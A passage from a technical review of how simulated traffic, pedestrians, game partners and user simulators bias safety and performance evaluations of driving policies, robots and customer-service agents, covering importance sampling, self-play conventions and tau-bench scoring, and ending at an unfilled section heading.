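The policy under test looks more dangerous than it is when simulated agents react too little, and safer than it is when they avoid collisions too well. Some entries in the 2023 challenge avoided collisions by discarding simulated futures that contained one and trying again. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove collisions the test car caused. It also removes the distracted drivers found in real traffic.

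Both errors grow with the number of conflicts a policy creates. If `f` is the share of scenarios in which the policy forces another driver to react, and `c` is the chance that such a conflict ends in a collision, then for these conflicts

```
bias = f · (c_simulated − c_real)
```

Suppose a smooth planner creates such a conflict in 1% of scenarios and an abrupt planner creates one in 10%. Suppose also that real people would collide in 2% of these conflicts, agents that react too little in 14% (roughly SMART's figure in *ReactSim-Bench*), and agents that avoid perfectly in none.

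| Other drivers | Smooth planner | Abrupt planner |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.02% | 0.20% |
| Agents that react too little | 0.14% | 1.40% |
| Agents that always avoid | 0% | 0% |

The agents that react too little make both rates seven times too high, but the abrupt planner still correctly ranks as worse. With the perfect avoiders the difference disappears, and the abrupt planner may even rank higher if the score also rewards progress.

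One traffic model can make both errors. IDM, for example, brakes reliably for a vehicle ahead but does not react to one alongside. The overall collision rate in simulation could then match the real one by chance, even though a planner that merges often would look too dangerous and one that brakes often would look too safe.

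## Adversarial vehicles and the recovery of a real-world crash rate

Testers use adversarial agents to find situations in which a policy fails, so that developers can fix it. They also use them to estimate how often the policy would crash in real traffic, without simulating the huge number of uneventful miles between crashes. The policy's raw crash rate among adversarial agents is useful only for finding failures.

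That rate may not even rank two planners correctly. Suppose that in natural traffic the car ahead brakes hard in 1 in 1,000 runs, and another car cuts in dangerously in 1 in 10,000. An adversarial test makes each happen in half of its runs.

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes when the car ahead brakes hard | 1% | 3% |
| Crashes when another car cuts in | 10% | 1% |
| Crash rate in the adversarial test | 5.5% | 2% |
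| Crash rate in natural traffic | 20 per million runs | 31 per million runs |

The test makes cut-ins as common as hard braking, so Planner A looks almost three times as dangerous there, even though it crashes less often in natural traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which introduces a traffic simulator for safety tests, makes the same objection to estimating crash rates from any fixed set of scenarios.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two separate tests. A competency test, modelled on the human driving test, checks whether the car avoids a collision in every one of a set of difficult cases. The other test estimates a crash rate. *Part II* (2026) applies both to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. It collided in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian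 crossed away from a crosswalk, and in none of the cut-ins. The researchers chose the cases to cover a range of difficulty, not to match how often each one occurs, so the 79% doesn't show how often Autoware would hit pedestrians on a street.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling converts results from adversarial traffic into a rate for natural traffic. Let `x` be everything the background agents do in a run, `p(x)` its probability in natural traffic and `q(x)` its probability in the adversarial simulator. Let `1(crash)` be 1 if the policy crashes in that run and 0 if it doesn't. Then

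```
crash rate = Σ p(x) · 1(crash)
           = Σ q(x) · 1(crash) · p(x)/q(x)
           = E_q[ 1(crash) · p(x)/q(x) ]
```

The second line only multiplies and divides by `q(x)`, but this turns the sum into an average over runs drawn from `q`. Testers can therefore estimate it by running the adversarial simulator and weighting each crash by `p(x)/q(x)`. If the simulator made a crash's circumstances a thousand times more common than they are naturally, that crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

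Suppose a dangerous cut-in has a natural probability of 0.0001 per run and causes a crash 2% of the time, and that the policy never crashes otherwise. The true rate is then 2 crashes per million runs. In 10,000 natural runs there would be about one cut-in and most likely no crash. A sampler that forces the cut-in in half of 10,000 runs produces about 100 crashes, a raw rate of 1%. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so

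```
estimate = 100 · 0.0002 / 10,000 = 0.000002
```

which is the correct 2 in a million. It would take about 50 million natural runs to see 100 crashes, so the sampler reduces the work by a factor of 5,000.

The estimate depends on the assumed cut-in probability of 0.0001. If real drivers make this cut-in with probability 0.0003, the true crash rate is 6 in a million and the estimate is a third of the true rate. More runs don't correct the error, because the policy still crashes in 2% of the cut-ins and each crash still gets the same weight. They only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number.

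### How NADE chooses the attacker and the moment

The weight in the example was a single fraction, but in continuous traffic it is a product with one factor for every manoeuvre whose probability the simulator has changed. Such products quickly become very large or very small. In the highway simulations in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), the eight cars nearest the test car made roughly 350 to 380 manoeuvres per mile. If a simulator made each of 380 manoeuvres 10% more likely than it naturally is, the weight after one mile would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

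Their solution, the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE), leaves almost all of the traffic alone. They first built natural traffic from recorded highway driving. Every second, each simulated car draws one of 33 manoeuvres, either a lane change to the left or right or one of 31 accelerations. The probabilities are the frequencies with which recorded drivers chose each manoeuvre in similar positions. NADE then adds four steps:

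1. For every manoeuvre open to each nearby car, it multiplies the natural probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre will lead to a crash with the test car. The product is the manoeuvre's criticality.
2. It adds up the criticality of each car's manoeuvres. The car with the highest total becomes the attacker for that second. If every total is zero, there is no attacker.
3. It draws the attacker's manoeuvre `u` from a mixture of natural and dangerous behaviour, while all other cars continue to behave naturally:

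```
q(u) = ε · p(u) + (1 − ε) · criticality(u) / total criticality
```

4. It records `p(u)/q(u)` for the manoeuvre drawn. The product of these factors is the weight of the run.

Testers treat the policy under test as a black box, so they must get the chance of a crash in the first step from another source. Feng and colleagues used a surrogate for the test car that follows IDM and a standard lane-changing rule.

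The NADE study tested two policies, one rule-based and one trained by reinforcement learning. NADE altered between five and seven manoeuvres per mile, less than 2% of those made by nearby vehicles. The learned policy crashed in 4.6% of the 400 m runs. After weighting, its estimated rate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, so the unweighted rate per mile was almost 300,000 times too high.

For this policy, NADE needed about 6,000 times fewer runs than natural traffic did to get a 90% confidence interval of ±30%. This reduction is much smaller than the increase in crashes because the weights vary so much from one crash to the next. By my calculation, NADE needed more than 1,000 crashes to reach the precision that about 30 natural crashes would give.

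### Dense reinforcement learning

In NADE the researchers set the mixing weight ε by hand. Two years later, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set the probability of an attack from moment to moment. The criticality calculation still picks the car and the manoeuvre. Training runs without a crash score zero, and those that end in a crash receive a penalty that grows with the crash's weight in the estimate. This pushes the network to make the more probable kinds of crash common in the simulator, so that no single crash dominates the estimate.

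Ordinary reinforcement learning does badly at this task because almost nothing in a run affects whether there is a crash, so the useful signal is lost in noise. Dense reinforcement learning trains only on critical steps, where at least one move available to the background cars would change the chance of a crash. In practice, the researchers identified these steps with a criticality measure covering about the next second. They removed the other steps, joined the critical ones into a shorter sequence and passed the penalty back along it. For 400 m runs on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.78% of steps, and 95.7% of runs had no critical steps.

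Feng and colleagues prove that these cuts leave the average learning signal unchanged and reduce its variance. In a separate experiment, they trained a network solely to cause crashes. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, while the dense version learned to raise the crash rate.

If the network being trained generates its own training runs and misses an attack that works, it never gets the data that would correct the mistake. Feng and colleagues warn that training can also steer such a network away from crashes that are hard to evaluate, which makes the policy under test look safer. The version they trained this way did underestimate the crash rate. To avoid this, they generated all training runs with a fixed rule that attacks with a probability of 1% at critical moments.

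The table shows how many runs each method needed to reach the same ±30% precision.

| Test | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADE, rule-based policy | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 times |
| NADE, learned policy | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 times |
| Dense learning, two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Dense learning, three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
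| Dense learning, German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

As a check, Feng and colleagues compared 3.15 million adversarial runs with 234 million runs in unaltered traffic. The raw crash rates were 3,210 per million adversarial runs and 0.158 per million unaltered runs. After weighting, the rates agreed for each type of crash, and so did the distributions of impact speeds and near misses. However, the unaltered runs contained only about 37 crashes, so their crash rate is uncertain by about 27% either way. The comparison could therefore easily miss an error of 20%, though it would reveal a threefold error.

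The largest reported speed-up, about 100,000-fold, comes from tests in which a real car running Autoware drove on a track among virtual cars. The tests needed only 156 runs at one track and 117 at another. However, Feng and colleagues had replaced the traffic based on recordings with randomised IDM cars, because the full version would have taken around 10,000 laps. The resulting crash rates are for Autoware among randomised IDM cars, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rates among human drivers.

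### What "unbiased" means here

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean that on average the method gives the same answer as their simulated natural traffic. In terms of evaluation bias,

```
raw adversarial rate − real rate
    = [ R(policy, q) − R(policy, p) ]              removed by weighting
    + [ R(policy, p) − R(policy, real others) ]    remains
```

The second bracket is the evaluation bias of the natural traffic model, which importance sampling does not correct. Importance sampling removes the first bracket only under certain conditions.

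The sampler `q` must give some probability to every crash that can occur under the natural driving distribution `p`. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested an emergency collision-avoidance system among aggressive IDM cars and reweighted the results to natural driving. The aggressive cars all had desired time headways between 0.3 and 0.5 s. Drivers who prefer 1.6 s never appear in this traffic, so reweighting cannot recover the crashes they would have been involved in. This may matter little if close followers cause most crashes.

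NADE formally satisfies the condition, because its mixture always includes some natural behaviour. (The 2026 version of the formula in Part I omits that term and sets ε to 3,000. This is presumably a misprint, since the probabilities would add up to 3,000 instead of 1.) But a crash that is possible in the simulator can still be too rare to show up. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that NADE may underestimate the crash rate of a policy with weaknesses that the surrogate doesn't share, because it will rarely test those weaknesses.

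Suppose the policy in the cut-in example has a second weakness that causes 3 crashes per million natural runs. The sampler doesn't provoke it, so it can cause crashes only in the 5,000 runs without a forced cut-in, and only at its natural rate. In 98.5% of such tests it causes none, and the estimate is about 2 in a million when the true rate is 5 in a million. In the other 1.5% it causes a crash with a weight of about 2, and the estimate rises to around 200 in a million. The average over many repetitions equals the true rate, but a single test will almost certainly give a figure that is too low. Yang and colleagues recommend using several different surrogates, so that the attacks cover more of the weaknesses a policy might have.

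The mixture limits each factor in a NADE weight to at most 1/ε. With ε at 0.5, each factor is at most 2, but the weight could still reach 1,024 after ten attacked moments. Testers usually calculate the confidence interval from the same runs as the estimate, so the interval will be too narrow if a rare crash with a large weight hasn't happened yet. They can reduce the variation by subtracting from each result a correlated quantity whose average is already known. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used this method to cut the number of runs to about a tenth of what NADE needed.

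The natural traffic distribution `p` in the 2021 study is based on a great deal of data, but only from dry highways in daylight. Its simulated cars choose their manoeuvres independently of each other and never brake harder than 4 m/s², though real cars can brake about twice as hard in an emergency. A crash that begins with such hard braking has zero probability under `p`, so the crash-rate estimate omits it however many attacks the simulator runs.

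Recordings of ordinary driving also contain very few crashes, so they provide the least data on the most serious mistakes. Liu and colleagues therefore add human error to the traffic. At each step, a simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the rates of different errors until the mix of crash types resembles real crash statistics. In the resulting traffic, simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes another traffic model that reproduces crash and near-miss statistics.

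This is far better than using traffic that nobody has compared with real crashes. But the agreement is partly a result of the researchers tuning the traffic to crash data. As with the realism scores for learned traffic, a good match doesn't show how the simulated drivers would respond to a car that drives unlike a person.

An error in `p` matters more when the policy is good. Liu and colleagues estimate that Autoware crashes about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. A threefold error wouldn't change that conclusion. Importance sampling wasn't really necessary either, since 10,000 miles in ordinary simulated traffic would have produced about 30 crashes. The rule-based policy in the 2021 study crashed once every 513,000 miles, against 479,000 for human drivers on US highways. Testers need importance sampling for policies this good, but an error of 10% in the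 traffic model could reverse the comparison with human drivers.

### Attacks that no driver could avoid or would make

An attacker with no restrictions can hit any planner, for example by swerving into it from the next lane. Developers learn nothing from such a crash about how to improve the planner. An estimate of the crash rate must still include unavoidable crashes at their natural frequency, because they happen on real roads too. Attacks that no person would make contribute nothing to the estimate, because their natural probability `p` is zero.

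A search for failures that doesn't use `p` needs explicit limits on which cases to include. In their competency test, Liu and colleagues calculate how hard the test car would have to brake to avoid a collision in each cut-in, and compare this with how hard human drivers braked in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. They exclude cases that would require harder braking than any of those drivers used, and trivial cases that require almost none.

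This is a reasonable filter, but it only covers what happens after the cut-in begins. A planner that lingers in other drivers' blind spots will face more unavoidable cut-ins than one that doesn't, a difference the crash-rate test can detect but the competency test can't. The human standard may also be too lenient for software, which could react faster than any of the recorded drivers.

Excluding attacks that no person would make is harder. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) first runs the policy among replayed cars and records its path. It then makes one car the attacker and selects that car's path from several proposed by a model trained on real traffic. Each path's score is the product of its plausibility, its likelihood of causing a collision and its smoothness. An impossible path scores zero, but a path that is a tenth as plausible as another can still be chosen if it is more than ten times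 as likely to hit the test car. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) reports the realism of its attacks separately from their danger, so a reader can see whether increasing one reduced the other.

An attack by several vehicles can be implausible even when each vehicle's movement is plausible. In one crash that Feng and colleagues generated, a car cut in from the front right, another changed lanes from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, boxing in the test car. Real drivers make each of these moves, but very rarely all three at once. Importance sampling would give this crash a tiny weight, whereas a simple count of failures treats it like any other.

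Tests with adversarial vehicles also tend to reveal only the failures that involve an attack. Liu and colleagues cite research in which over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. One fault they found in Autoware, which its developers then fixed, made it stop unexpectedly in some roundabouts.

### Failure rates under attack in recent tests

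*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) measured how much attacks raise the failure rates of two learned planners. A failure is an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area. These are the results for 82 scenarios in which the car ahead brakes:

| Planner | Original scene | Under attack | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
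| Flow Planner | 14% | 57% | 43 points (32 to 52) |
| Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% | 20 points (11 to 29) |

Almost all the failures under attack were at-fault collisions with the braking car, so they probably reflect real weaknesses in the planners. The planners ranked in the same order as in the original scenes, but the gap between them grew from 5 percentage points to 29. The attack therefore distinguishes them much more clearly, at least in how they handle a braking car.

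The size of the increase depends on the attack. In the study's main comparisons, its own attacks added between 5 and 15 points to the planners' failure rates. A competing method moved the attacking car a median of 23.7 m from its original path, compared with 9.4 m for the study's method, and made both planners fail even more often in one of the two datasets. A failure rate under attack therefore partly reflects how much freedom the attacker had, and two such rates are comparable only if the attackers had similar limits. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by treating its tests with learned adversarial traffic as a stress test, separate from the ordinary closed-loop score.

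Converting the 57% and 28% into crash rates requires knowing how often real drivers brake as the attacker did. Interpreting failures with simulated users who are difficult on purpose requires the same kind of information.

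## Simulated pedestrians and game partners that cooperate too well

Adversarial agents make failures more common in a simulator than they are among people. If the agents instead cooperate with the policy under test better than people would, they make failures less common. Some simulated pedestrians cooperate too well because they follow a rule to step aside. Game partners and simulated drivers can do so because they are copies of the policy and behave as it does.

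### Walkers who make half the correction

Developers of robots that move through crowds often train and test them among simulated walkers. A common rule for these walkers is Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance, or ORCA. *3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) describes how it works for two agents. Each calculates `u`, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time. It then makes at least half of that change and assumes that the other agent will do the same:

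```
new velocity of agent 1 = v1 + u/2
new velocity of agent 2 = v2 − u/2
new relative velocity   = (v1 − v2) + u
```

In a crowd, every neighbour adds one such constraint, and the agent picks a velocity that satisfies them all. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) describes this as a linear programming problem. *The impact of catastrophic collisions and collision avoidance on a swarming behavior* (2019) notes that ORCA permits more velocities than a rule based on the others continuing in a straight line. An ORCA agent may therefore head for a gap that will be wide enough only if another agent moves aside too.

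Sharing the correction keeps the agents from oscillating. If both made the full correction, each would then find its way clear, turn back towards its goal and recreate the conflict. *NH-TTC* (2019) explains the oscillation this way. ORCA also determines which way each agent swerves, because the two use the same `u` with opposite signs. Two people meeting in a corridor have no such guarantee and sometimes both step to the same side.

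Suppose a robot and a walker, each 0.6 m wide, approach almost exactly head-on at 1 m/s each. When they are 6 m apart, `u` is about 0.2 m/s, so each moves sideways at about 0.1 m/s and they just pass. If the walker ignores the robot, the robot's half of the correction isn't enough at first, but the robot makes half of the remaining correction at each update. With four updates a second, it makes over nine tenths of the correction within a second and gets past. *NH-TTC* reports the same convergence for its own version of the rule.

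At short range there isn't time for this. If the walker appears from behind a pillar 1.2 m away, `u` is 1 m/s. The two still pass if both immediately make their half of the correction. If only the robot does, it hits the walker within half a second. It could have prevented the collision by making the full correction immediately.

### Walkers who can or cannot see the robot

Researchers can choose whether the simulated walkers see the robot. In the visible setting, walkers avoid the robot as they avoid each other. In the invisible setting, they avoid only each other, which resembles log replay from the robot's point of view. Each run ends when the robot reaches its goal, collides or runs out of time.

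The ORCA rule implies roughly these results for three simple robots:

| Robot | Walkers see it | Walkers don't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Never gives way | Fast, with few collisions | Many collisions |
| Makes half the correction | Almost no collisions | Collisions at short range |
| Stops until the way is clear | Arrives late | Times out, or a walker hits it |

In the visible setting, where simulated pedestrians can see the robot, a robot that never gives way looks safe because the pedestrians move around it. At each step they make half of the remaining correction, until they have done all the avoiding. The robot's fault shows only in encounters at short range.

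A robot that stops is harder to assess. A robot trained among walkers who can't see it learns that nobody will make room, so in a dense crowd it may wait for a gap that never comes. If the walkers in the test can't see the robot either, this behaviour looks necessary because nobody makes room. If they can see it, they walk round it until the way is clear, so the robot may still count as a success and the fault appears only in its travel time. In both settings, a collision rate reported without the timeout rate is misleading, since a robot can avoid causing any collision by never moving.

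Real crowds include both people who notice a robot and people who don't. Suppose a robot that never gives way collides with none of the people who notice it and with 20% of those who don't. If 5% of people don't notice it, the true collision rate is 1% per encounter. A test in which the robot is visible to every simulated pedestrian would give 0%, and a test in which it is invisible to them all would give 20%.

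Simulated agents that don't react to a policy can also make it look safer than it is, as a driving example suggests. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a driving policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, among pedestrians who crossed the road on fixed paths. In 64 test scenarios with such a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 14%, drove across in front in 15% and passed behind in 71%. The researchers count passing behind as yielding. It is safe when the pedestrian can't slow down or turn back, but a real person who saw the car coming might hesitate or step back into its path. When the pedestrian was waiting at the roadside, the policy stopped in only 39% of scenarios.

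*SHRED* (2026) trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together so that its pedestrians can react. But pedestrians that learn alongside one driving policy may adapt to that policy's exact behaviour.

### Overcooked with copies, a human proxy and real people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks earn 20 points as a team by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook and serving it in a dish. The game measures coordination and is relevant to safety only by analogy, because cooks who bump into each other lose nothing but time.

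There were five kitchen layouts:

- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks easily get in each other's way.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** places each cook closer to a different part of the job.
- **Coordination Ring** makes both cooks travel around a ring.
- **Forced Coordination** separates them so that neither can serve a soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit** rewards passing onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it.

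Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by self-play, with a copy of itself as the other cook, and others in a population of three. They trained another mostly with a model that imitated human players. They then tested each agent with a human proxy, a second imitation model built from separate recordings. Together, the two imitation models used only 12 to 17 recorded games per layout.

The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated people, while the agent trained with a human model did considerably better. Some of the drop is unavoidable because the proxy is a weaker player. To separate the two effects, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself:

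```
score with copies − score with proxy
    = (score with copies − gold standard)    the proxy plays less well
    + (gold standard − score with proxy)     the agent doesn't suit this partner
```

Both parts were positive, so the proxy's weaker play didn't account for the whole drop.

Next, 60 people each played all five layouts with one of the three kinds of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than both others in three layouts and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people worked out how to play with the self-play agents, which the proxy couldn't do.

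If so, testing self-play agents with copies of themselves overestimated how well they would do with people, and testing them with the proxy underestimated it. The comparison is approximate, because the agents in the user study were trained with slightly different settings from the agents in the simulations.

Carroll and colleagues left 41 games out of their main analysis. In some, the person did nothing or the game was too short. In many others, the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see how it would cope. With these games included, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06 instead of 0.01). Excluding the games makes sense in a study of willing partners, but a safety evaluation would need to include people who don't cooperate, because robots in public places will meet them.

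### How private conventions raise the score

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for a given part of the task. A copy does the same, so the two never meet head-on. People have no such preference, and the agents kept bumping into them until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited there for the person to serve the soup while that person was filling the bottom pot.

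Both directions around the ring work equally well, so training can settle on either. If a task involves `n` such choices with two equally good options each, and each training run settles them at random, then

```
chance that two copies agree on everything         = 1
chance that two separate runs agree on everything  = (1/2)^n
```

With three choices, the second probability is 1 in 8. The test with copies doesn't reveal this, because the agent never meets a partner who chose differently.

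Carroll and colleagues also explain why self-play works so well in competitive games such as Go. The agent prepares for its opponent's best reply, so any other reply can only help it. In their example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the agent counts on its partner to make the best move, and a different move can leave both worse off than the agent expected. In their cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points, but the human makes a different move and both get 1. Driving is partly cooperative, since all the drivers want to avoid a crash.

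### Training with varied partners

An obvious remedy is to train with many different partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes fictitious co-play, which uses self-play agents from several separate runs, along with earlier, less skilled versions of each. Another method, CoMeDi, searches for partners that score badly when paired with one another, so that their conventions differ.

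Partners can follow different conventions and still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a cooking game with onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so all the training partners make onion soup. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. Testing the agent with more partners trained the same way wouldn't have revealed the problem.

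Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training one agent for many kitchens might force it to learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines this idea with varied partners in a method called CECP. CECP outperformed five other methods, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, with unfamiliar agents and with human proxies on the five original layouts. It also outperformed them when 73 people played with all six kinds of agent on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

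This is encouraging for using proxies, at least to pick the best method. It doesn't show that proxies predict how large the differences between methods will be with people. The participants also knew they were there to play a cooperative game.

### Driving policies trained with copies

According to Sisask and colleagues, Gigaflow, a self-play driving system from 2025, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) puts human drivers in the United States at about 800,000 km per police-reported crash. Gigaflow's distance is almost four times as long, but the system was tested in self-play as well as trained in it, so the result is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among human drivers.

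Sisask and colleagues built a similar system and showed how copies of a policy can avoid crashes without following the rules of the road. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the cars would collide if neither slowed down. The policy drove both cars, and there were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way in only one encounter.

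A human driver on the main road would normally expect the other car to wait. The test doesn't show how often a crash would follow, because the policy might still brake once it detected that the other driver wasn't slowing down. In another simulator, CARLA, where the traffic consisted of rule-based cars, two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it didn't yield at a four-way stop.

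The simulated drivers adopted this convention even though their driving styles varied. Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow in giving each driver different reward weights, so some tried much harder than others to avoid collisions. None of the rewards covered who should go first at a stop line, so the drivers could differ in caution and still share the same wrong habit, much as in the onion soup problem.

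Distelzweig and colleagues report in the most detail how a self-play policy performs with other partners. The table shows the at-fault collision rates behind the pattern in the Waymax section. The aggressive, normal and cautious drivers are versions of one separately trained self-play policy with different reward weights.

| Other cars | Busy scenes | Random scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% | 0.3% |
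| Aggressive drivers | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Normal drivers | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.7% |
| Cautious drivers | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 9.5% |

In the busy scenes, the policy caused over six times as many collisions among cautious drivers as among aggressive ones, which suggests that its copies are not easy partners simply because they yield. The policy probably learned behaviour suited to cars that keep moving briskly, as its copies do. The Waymax policy had a different problem, since it did better among cars that yield.

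SMART is the most human-like of these traffic models by the Waymo realism score, so the 4.6% is probably a better guide to real traffic than the 0.5%. Replayed cars cutting in can't fully explain the 21.2% in log replay, because the rule-based planner PDM caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same scenes. PDM also met fewer conflicts, since it reached its goal in only 21% of the scenes, compared with 64% for the self-play policy.

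### Adding a little human driving

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* tests a remedy that is closer to Carroll and colleagues' use of a human model. The researchers first train an imitation model on a small sample of human driving. They then train a policy by self-play, with a penalty for choosing actions that the imitation model considers unlikely:

```
loss = self-play loss + 0.075 · KL(imitation model ‖ policy)
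```

The KL term measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the imitation model's in the situations the policy encounters. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a similar idea with a much larger reference model.

These are the results in 10,000 Waymo scenes that the policies had not trained on:

| Policy | Collisions with copies | Collisions in replay | At-fault collisions in replay |
|---|---|---|---|
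| Self-play only | 1.0% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Self-play and 30 minutes of human driving | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving | 6.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut the at-fault rate in replay by two thirds. Some of this gain may come from staying closer to the recordings, which also helped imitation-trained planners in nuPlan. The self-play policy was on average 13.3 m ahead of or behind the recorded driver along the route, compared with 5.6 m for the policy with human data. The human data also helped among IDM cars, but less than in replay. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, it lowered the at-fault rate from 3.8% to 2.8% among IDM cars and from 4.9% to 2.6% in replay.

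SMART had more collisions with copies of itself than with replayed cars, so copies aren't always easy partners. SMART learned from recordings and never trained with its copies. The study found the same pattern in policies trained by reinforcement learning against replayed cars only, which caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests and 0.8–1.2% of tests with copies. A self-play policy has an advantage with copies because it trained with them.

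Training a policy among both copies of itself and other traffic may make it less dependent on the copies, but it doesn't necessarily make it a better driver. *DriveZero* compared its usual training, in which one learning car drives among replayed and IDM cars, to self-play versions that added as many as ten copies of the learning car. Average scores over six closed-loop tests were about the same, even though the self-play versions had trained for twice as many updates.

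None of these driving studies tested a policy among real drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* describes its replayed and IDM cars as proxies for people and leaves open how well the results apply to real roads.

### Yielding by rule and sharing habits

Simulated pedestrians controlled by ORCA make room for any robot they detect, whatever policy controls it. A tester can check for this by sending a robot straight through the crowd without letting it react to anybody. If it rarely collides, the pedestrians are doing most of the avoiding. Game partners that are copies of the tested policy help only a policy that shares their habits. The tester can check for this kind of help by replacing the copies with agents from a separate training run. If the score falls although the new agents are just as skilled, the policy was relying on shared conventions.

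The two kinds of help also distort comparisons differently. Walkers who always yield make careful and careless robots look alike. In a test with copies, each policy meets different partners:

```
score of A = R(A, copies of A)
score of B = R(B, copies of B)
```

If policy A has the lower failure rate, it may be the safer driver, or its copies may be easier to drive among. To compare A and B, a tester has to test both among the same background agents, preferably ones neither policy trained with.

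Separately trained agents are still imperfect stand-ins for people. They can share blind spots if they were trained with the same rewards, as the onion soup example shows. People also learn during the encounter, as the players did with Carroll and colleagues' agents, so a self-play policy can look better after a few minutes than at the first meeting. On a road, two drivers usually meet only once, for a few seconds, so they have little time to learn each other's habits.

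## Tau-bench: customer-service agents tested with simulated and real users

Developers also use simulated people to test AI agents that handle refunds or flight changes. The AI agent is the policy under test, and a user simulator plays the customer. The best-known test of this kind is tau-bench, which the software company Sierra released in June 2024. In 2026, two research teams replaced its simulated customers with real people and kept the agent and the scoring the same. The driving studies could rarely make this comparison.

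### How tau-bench scores a conversation

The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent gets the company's rules, such as a ban on changing basic economy tickets, and tools for looking up and changing orders or bookings. The user simulator gets a private instruction that describes the customer and what they want. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, they want to exchange only the thermostat.

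The agent has to find all this out by talking to the customer. At the end, software compares the company's database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer asked for. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

The Tau-bench score measures whether the agent completed the task within the rules, which is only part of safety. An agent that issues a forbidden refund and one that gives up both score zero. The score can also miss harm that doesn't show up in the database, such as misleading advice. A later section covers tests that measure harm directly.

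The scoring also has faults. In some tasks, the customer requests something the rules forbid, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that sent only empty messages passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, a public leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. The newest version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, includes corrections to the older tasks, but both comparisons with real people used the original tasks.

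### The same agent with 451 people

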